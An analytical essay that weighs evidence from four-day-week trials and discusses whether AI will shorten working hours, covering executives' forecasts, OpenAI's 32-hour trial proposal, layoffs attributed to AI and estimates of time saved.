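The most quoted number about the four-day week comes from Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, which gave its staff every Friday off in August 2019 and reported a 40 percent rise in productivity. Microsoft measured productivity as sales per employee and compared that month with August 2018. Lewis and colleagues list the trial among the noteworthy early pilots.

The 40 percent rise in sales per employee at Microsoft Japan is almost no evidence about the effect of shorter hours. If staff worked a fifth fewer hours, sales per hour must have risen by 75 percent, far more than rest and shorter meetings could plausibly achieve. A software company's sales in any one month depend mostly on earlier work and on when customers decide to buy. Customers in Japan had good reason to buy that summer because the sales tax was due to rise in October and Microsoft was going to stop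 supporting Windows 7 in January. The trial also lasted only a month, and Microsoft had no similar office on a five-day week for comparison.

Iceland's trials were larger and longer, but they didn't test a four-day week. Between 2015 and 2020, the city of Reykjavík and the national government shortened the week for about 2,500 public employees in offices, schools, social services and hospitals. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of such studies, puts the cut at 10 to 12 percent, from 40 hours to 35 or 36. Stress fell, and people found it easier to combine work with family life.

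In *Nelipäiväinen työviikko?*, a column published by Etla in July 2025, the Finnish economist Antti Kauhanen complains that press reports often cited Iceland as proof that a four-day week works. Iceland's cut of four or five hours a week is worth having, and it is about the size of the cuts that the British pilot achieved in practice. But it is only about half of a full day off, and the Icelandic trials were in public services, which have no sales figures to show whether output held up.

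### How good is the evidence?

Kauhanen calls the research behind the headlines miserable. He argues that a proper study needs a comparison group, ideally chosen at random, and precise measures of output, hours and other inputs. He says the Icelandic and British reports have none of these and come from organisations that campaign for a four-day week. His criticism is a little harsh on the Icelandic study, which did have a comparison group of 354 administrative staff. But its researchers used simple before-and-after tests and apparently didn't adjust for other differences between the groups.

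The complaint about campaigners is partly fair, because Autonomy, the research organisation that led the British reports, also helps employers shorten their week. Fan and Schor's team handled the staff surveys separately and did not show employers individual answers. They told the journal that they have no financial ties to 4 Day Week Global, which organised many of the trials, although they have spoken at its recruitment events.

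Self-selection is a more serious problem, because employers join if they expect a shorter week to work for them. In the UK pilot, 70 employers signed up and 61 started. Some of the other nine felt unprepared, and two decided that shorter hours weren't right for them. When the trial ended, 56 employers were continuing with the shorter week, and at least 54 still had it a year later. That is 89 percent of those that started and 77 percent of those that signed up. Both figures would probably be far lower among employers in general. Two thirds of the participating firms had 25 or fewer staff, and the largest groups were marketing agencies and professional services firms, so there is little evidence on factories, shops or large employers.

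Fan and her colleagues agreed with a referee that self-selection means their results "likely overestimate" the average effect. They said random assignment is very hard because few companies will let a researcher decide whether they shorten their week, and a small firm can't easily put half its staff on a different schedule. Fan suggests offering tax credits to companies that agree to be randomised, or studying large employers that introduce the change one department at a time. Until someone runs such a trial, the Portuguese study of a legal cut in hours is better evidence on output than any voluntary trial, because most of its firms had no choice.

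Another referee doubted that "working smarter" could make up for the loss of up to eight hours a week, especially in jobs such as nursing. The researchers answered that care providers and restaurants can gain instead by losing fewer staff. They also said that hiring had fallen during the trials, so the firms hadn't filled the gap with new employees. Both points are reasonable, but they are about costs rather than output.

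Defenders' best argument is that more than 90 percent of the companies chose to keep the shorter week. Fan told Scientific American that this suggests they weren't worried about profits. It is good evidence that the owners thought the change was worthwhile overall, including easier hiring and lower turnover. It is weaker evidence that output didn't fall, because taking back a day off is unpopular. In the UK pilot, 15 percent of employees said no amount of money would make them return to five days.

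Some employers abandoned the four-day week or had mixed results. Pignon and colleagues describe a small consultancy that went back to five days because its clients expected it to be available and its industry hadn't changed its hours. A large care company kept the policy but let staff take the day off only if they had finished their work. Head-office staff took the day off enthusiastically, while sites with strict minimum staffing had mixed results and some resentment. At the workforce company Safeguard Global, some people worked longer from Monday to Thursday, burned out and secretly worked on Fridays, and its chief executive dropped the mandatory four-day week, according to Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026).

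Trial reports include few employers that gave up the four-day week, because those employers are less likely to keep filling in surveys. Four4All, an EU-funded project led by the University of Salford, plans to study failed experiments as well as lasting ones. According to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?*, its data cover about 390 small and medium-sized firms and 12,000 workers, several times as many as in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study.

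### What the trials mean for AI

The UK pilot ended in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, so its firms saved time mainly by cutting meetings and reorganising work. They saved about four hours per person per week, nearly twice what American AI users reported saving in late 2024. Some employers could therefore have shortened the week before ChatGPT, but very few did. By early 2024 the 4 Day Week Campaign had accredited 152 of the UK's more than one million employers. This suggests that many firms lack a reason to give staff time off more than they lack a way to save time, and AI doesn't give them that reason.

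The pilot firms fixed the day off first and then made the work fit. Firms that want to use AI to shorten the week could learn from this, because the time AI saves tends to fill up with other tasks. Staff whose day off was less secure found it harder to switch off or make plans, and at one company that monitored productivity as a condition of the shorter week, some people opted out. A manager who lets people go home only once AI has saved them enough time would probably have similar problems, or get no shorter week at all.

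AI might also let firms cut hours further than they did in the trials. Going from 34 hours to 32 while keeping output the same requires about 6 percent more output per hour, roughly the gain implied by the time savings that the average American AI user reports. But these savings could overlap with those from the trials, since a firm that has already scrapped half its meetings gains less from software that summarises meetings.

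Whether AI makes a shorter week easier to keep is unknown. The 2022 pilot didn't collect data on AI use. The later British pilot ran when chatbots were already common in offices, but its 17 organisations are too few to compare heavy and light AI users. Even a clear difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret, because companies that are quick to try a new schedule are probably also quick to try new software.

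## What have company leaders promised about shorter weeks, and what have their firms done?

Company leaders have forecast working weeks of two to four days, but none of them commits their own firm to shorter hours in the forecasts below. The firms that shortened their week and partly credited AI are small.

### What the leaders said

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said in October 2023 that AI could cut future generations' working week from five days to three and a half (Fortune, 2023). In November 2025 he guessed that the developed world would reach a three-and-a-half-day week in "20, 30, 40 years" (Fortune, 2025). *Jamie Dimon says even though AI will eliminate some jobs* (Ma, 2025) reports a vaguer promise, that people would be working less hard "maybe one day". He has also said repeatedly that AI will eliminate jobs.

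The table gives his latest version, from Fortune (2026), with forecasts by other leaders. The forecasts by Huang, Yuan and Gates come from Burleigh's *Zoom’s CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon*, and Bezos's comes from Fore's *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households are on* (2026).

| Leader | When and where | Forecast | Condition or date |
|---|---|---|---|
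| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | August 2025 | "Probably" a four-day week, though people will be busier than now | If industries keep adopting AI at the current pace |
| Eric Yuan, Zoom | *New York Times*, September 2025 | Every company will support three or four days | If AI makes everyone's life better |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | *The Tonight Show*, 2025 | Asked whether people should work two or three days | AI does "most things" within ten years |
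| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan | CBS, 2026 | Three and a half days | In 30 years |
| Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | Fox News, October 2026 | Some people will support a family on three days' work | If productivity rises enough |

Huang expects people to be busier, so his four-day week could be a compressed one, with as much work as five days hold now. Bezos, by contrast, expects some people to earn so much per hour that they choose to work less, and some couples to live on one income. This is the income effect, and it requires workers to receive the gains as pay. He also expects employers to struggle to hire.

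At eight hours a day, Dimon's three-and-a-half-day week would be 28 hours. Producing as much in 28 hours as in 40 takes 43 percent more output per hour, which is growth of 1.2 percent a year over 30 years. Rich countries have managed about 2 percent a year over the long run, but people have taken only about a fifth of past gains as free time. If that continued, hourly output would have to rise sixfold before the average worker chose 28 hours, or by about 6 percent a year for 30 years. Without growth that fast, Dimon's forecast depends on workers and employers turning a larger share of the gains into free time than they have so far.

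Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was more sceptical when he spoke to the host of the podcast Relentless in July 2026 (Morse (2026), in *How to Start a Startup*). According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek*, he said that technology had never delivered a "four-hour workweek at mass scale" and that he didn't expect AI to change that. He argued that people compare themselves with others and keep finding new things to want, so they will be busier than they expected and secretly happy about it.

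The headlines went further than Altman did. *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to* (Tangermann, 2026) also reported his remark as ruling out any shorter week. Someone can doubt a target as extreme as a four-hour week and still expect 32 hours. However, Altman's explanation would apply to 32 hours too, and it is close to the usual account of why Keynes was wrong.

### What their companies did

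Henry Ford introduced the five-day week in his own factories. Today's leaders have mostly talked about shorter weeks for society as a whole, while their own companies' rules on working time have changed little or become stricter.

Fortune reported in 2025 that about 150,000 JPMorgan employees use language models every week and roughly 2,000 people there build AI systems. In early 2025 the bank told staff who worked partly from home to come in five days a week. In 2024 it capped junior investment bankers' hours, in most cases at 80 a week, nearly three times the 28 hours in Dimon's forecast. Gandhi reports in *AI to cut workweek to 3.5 days within decades* that Dimon expects the bank's workforce to stay the same size or grow. If hours don't fall either, the bank will be using the time AI saves to do more work.

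Dimon has also proposed ways to protect workers from AI. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, reports that Dimon thinks the government should be able to block layoffs caused by AI. In March 2026, Dimon suggested that the government give companies incentives to retrain people, move them or offer them early retirement. His examples did not include shorter hours, though these would be an obvious way to avoid layoffs.

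Amazon has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025, according to Fore, and plans to spend over $200 billion on capital investment in 2026, largely on data centres. Since January 2025 it has required office staff to come in five days a week. Bezos was describing families that can afford to work less, so the job cuts don't contradict him, but they show that people can also end up working fewer hours without choosing to.

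Huang and Yuan could shorten the week at the companies they run, but their remarks were about companies in general. Zoom's main change to working patterns came in 2023, when it told staff who live near an office to come in two days a week, which changed where they work but not their hours. Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020, so he no longer has a say in its hours. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025.

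### OpenAI's proposal for 32-hour trials

OpenAI has been more specific. In a 13-page paper of policy ideas published on 6 April 2026, it suggested that governments give employers and unions incentives to run time-limited trials of a 32-hour, four-day week with no loss of pay. The trials would have to "hold output and service levels constant", according to NDTV, and the employer would then turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid leave that staff can save up, or both.

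The condition on output is strict because a firm would have to measure output well enough to show it hadn't fallen, and few firms in past trials measured it that well.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists better benefits, higher pay and reduced hours as alternative forms of what it calls "efficiency dividends", so a company could follow its advice without reducing anyone's hours.

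The paper also proposes that AI gains improve workers' benefits when "routine workload declines and operating costs fall", according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. Many employers could see routine work decline without their operating costs falling. In the invented firm with ten employees, for example, costs fell only if two people left. A firm that saves only staff time may have to choose between lower costs and shorter hours.

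OpenAI followed up with money for research. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), updated in June, lists three next steps: collecting feedback, offering grants of up to $100,000 plus credits for using OpenAI's models, and holding discussions at a new workshop in Washington. None of these is a trial of shorter hours. In August the company chose 14 projects led by independent organisations (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The recipients include the think tanks American Enterprise Institute, Progressive Policy Institute and Tax Foundation (Chalfant, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, 2026). By early December 2026, no trial prompted by the paper had come to light, at OpenAI or anywhere else.

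OpenAI could run the trial itself, because few workplaces use AI more. By mid-August, coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own, ran for 3.1 workdays for each day a person on its research teams worked (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*). Four days of human work would therefore come with about 12 days of agent work. If each agent-day saved a researcher just 40 minutes, the team could take Fridays off and produce as much as it would in five days without agents. OpenAI reported that the agents had increased its code output and number of experiments, so it seems to have taken the gain as more research, which a company racing its rivals to build better AI has an obvious reason to do.

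### Firms that changed their hours

The best-known firm to shorten its week because of AI is Convictional, a software start-up with 12 employees. In June 2025 its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, cut the working week to 32 hours at the same pay and told staff to treat Fridays like weekends, Axios reported. Employees take turns being on call, one each week.

Kirkness told Axios that AI speeds up writing code but not the creative thinking that solves a problem, and that people need rest to do that thinking well. In his view nearly all that matters now is creativity, judgement, skill with AI and knowing the customer, none of which depends on hours worked. He didn't claim that AI had saved a fifth of everyone's time. Unlike the usual argument, his would justify a shorter week even if AI saved little time overall, but only if a rested engineer does as much good thinking in four days as in five.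 He gave no output figures, and the company had only just made the change.

Earthly, a climate technology company founded in London, adopted a four-day week after a six-month trial and had kept it for more than two years by November 2023, according to *AI should make the 4-day work week possible for millions of workers* (Prakash, 2023). The company began using ChatGPT for research and brainstorming only in 2023, after the shorter week was in place. Its chief executive, Oliver Bolton, said AI helped staff do more in their four days. AI may have made the schedule easier to keep, but it was not why Earthly adopted it.

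Other firms have given up the four-day week since AI tools spread. The payments company Bolt dropped it in 2025, citing gaps in execution, and the British web-hosting firm Krystal ended its trial after service backlogs built up, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Having AI tools is evidently not enough to sustain a four-day week, though neither case shows that they can't help.

Some AI start-ups have asked for longer weeks instead. In 2025 several in San Francisco and New York adopted or advertised "996" schedules, which run from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. Rilla, a New York company that makes AI software for sales teams, warned job applicants to expect about 70 hours a week in person. These firms build AI and also use it heavily, so a shortage of time-saving tools can't explain the hours. Their staff often own shares that could become very valuable if the company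 beats its rivals, so extra hours seem more worthwhile. Such firms are a small and unusual part of the economy.

Workdays may also be longer at more ordinary workplaces. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors how people work, found that AI users worked 90 minutes more a day than non-users, which would add up to nearly a full extra workday each week. But people with heavy workloads have the most reason to try AI, so much of the gap could have existed before they used it.

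### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies have announced far more layoffs because of AI than shorter weeks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. If AI did take over all the work of those people, at 40 hours a week each, the hours saved could instead have given about a million workers an extra day off every week.

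Companies decide which layoffs to blame on AI, and their explanations can overstate or understate its role. An employer that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors it is becoming more efficient. Some companies cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't do those people's work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, has said that the money for the roles is going to AI whether or not it replaces the people in them.

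The monthly figures also vary widely. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, and only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements, or a change in which explanation companies think sounds best, can shift the figure a great deal. For 2026 as a whole, market and economic conditions have overtaken AI as the reason companies give most often for job cuts.

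However, the count leaves out jobs that companies never advertise and people they don't replace. Using a model that tries to measure AI's effect on employment directly, Goldman estimated the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few will go to people such as laid-off graphic designers.

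### How far the savings are from a free day

Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without reducing output means saving a fifth of the hours, which requires 25 percent more output in each remaining hour. The table compares this with the time savings that workers report, assuming that employers gave all the saved time back to workers. It includes a survey from *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026), which Schawbel carried out with GoTo, a company that sells software for remote work and IT support.

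| Who | Share of hours saved | Week if staff got it all back | Progress towards 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users in Denmark, 2023–2024 | 3.0% | 38.8 hours | 15% |
| All US workers, mid-2026 | 2.2% | 39.1 hours | 11% |
| US workers who use AI, mid-2026 | About 5.5% | 37.8 hours | 28% |
| Employees in Schawbel's survey, 2026 | Over 25% | Under 30 hours | Over 100% |

If Schawbel's figure were typical, AI users could already take Fridays off and go home early on another day. The figure is nearly five times the estimate from the economists' US survey, and it comes from a company that sells workplace software. Some groups, especially programmers, probably save that much time, but the average is unlikely to be so high.

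Wider use of AI won't close the gap by itself. Even if every American worker used AI and saved as much time as current users do, the total saving would be about 5.5 percent. The saving per user would also have to rise almost fourfold. It has hardly changed since late 2024, though the survey may miss growth among the heaviest users.

The time saved depends on how much of the job AI can help with and how much faster it makes that part. Current US users cut the time for tasks they do with AI by roughly a quarter. At that rate, AI would have to help with 80 percent of a person's work to save a full day a week. If it halved the time, 40 percent would be enough, and if it cut the time by nine tenths, 22 percent. A programmer whose agents write most of the code could plausibly save that much now, but a nurse or a shop assistant probably couldn't.

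A forecast of how much AI could cut working hours differs from a forecast of how much they will fall. The research group Autonomy calculated in 2023 that, if employers turned the gains from AI into time off, hours could fall by at least a tenth for 88 percent of British workers, and 8.8 million could move to a 32-hour week within ten years without losing pay, as Prakash reports. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute told Prakash that any technology that raises productivity allows people to work less in principle, and that the question is whether they do.

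### Would employers gain from giving the time back?

Joe O'Connor is a consultant who has led four-day-week trials in Britain, Ireland and North America. In *Employers Are Overlooking A Powerful AI Productivity Incentive* (Ascott, 2026), he describes "performance punishment", in which people who finish early get more work, so someone who finds a faster method has reason to keep quiet about it. He thinks that if the whole team gets Friday off as long as it meets its targets, everyone has a reason to share the method and drop pointless meetings.

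This fits surveys, which have found that many workers use AI without telling their employer and few have received anything for the time they save. O'Connor adds that people who expect AI to replace them won't help much with introducing it. Promising time off gives them another reason to help, provided they believe the company won't cut jobs later.

A bonus could serve the same purpose, though. If someone on 60,000 a year saves 5 percent of their hours, the time is worth 3,000, and the firm could pay them half of that and keep the rest. Because a bonus can be any size, it doesn't require the 20 percent saving that a free day each week does. Time off does have the advantage of going to the whole team, so nobody has to work out who saved what. Firms could also start with less than a full day off a week. O'Connor himself mentions four-and-a-half-day weeks and nine-day fortnights, and a nine-day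 fortnight requires a saving of only 10 percent.

He also argues that shorter hours help small firms hire people they could not otherwise afford, and says he has seen them compete successfully with much larger technology companies. Schawbel cites an earlier trial in which 42 percent of staff said they would want a pay rise of 26 to 50 percent to return to five days. People may exaggerate such figures when they don't have to act on them, but even half of that would be expensive for a rival trying to hire them. The advantage would shrink if many employers offered an extra day off, so although it gives one firm a good reason to go first, it is a weaker reason to expect a whole economy to follow.

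Schawbel, who has researched the four-day week for seven years, agrees that it can work but doesn't believe AI will bring it about. He writes that when employees can process three reports in the time two used to take, employers usually give them a fourth. Personal computers and the internet also made people faster, but work spread into evenings and weekends. By his figures, the average American work week has fallen only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 now.

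Mark Dixon, chief executive of the office-space company IWG, says businesses can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and can't pass the difference on to customers. His argument is too simple if AI does the work of the lost hours. In the invented firm, the 32-hour week cost the owners only the price of the AI, 2 percent of sales. Dixon's argument is much stronger once rivals use the same tools to cut their prices.

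Schawbel concludes that shorter hours depend on policy. In Iceland, 86 percent of the workforce now has shorter hours or the right to them, while US law still sets the standard week at 40 hours. Iceland's example supports him because most of the change came before ChatGPT and the cuts were much smaller than a full day. But he underrates what a single employer can do. Convictional shortened its week without a new law, as did the firms that kept a shorter week after a trial. A chief executive who expects a four-day week could start with a trial in one department, which would cost far less than many such executives have already invested in AI.
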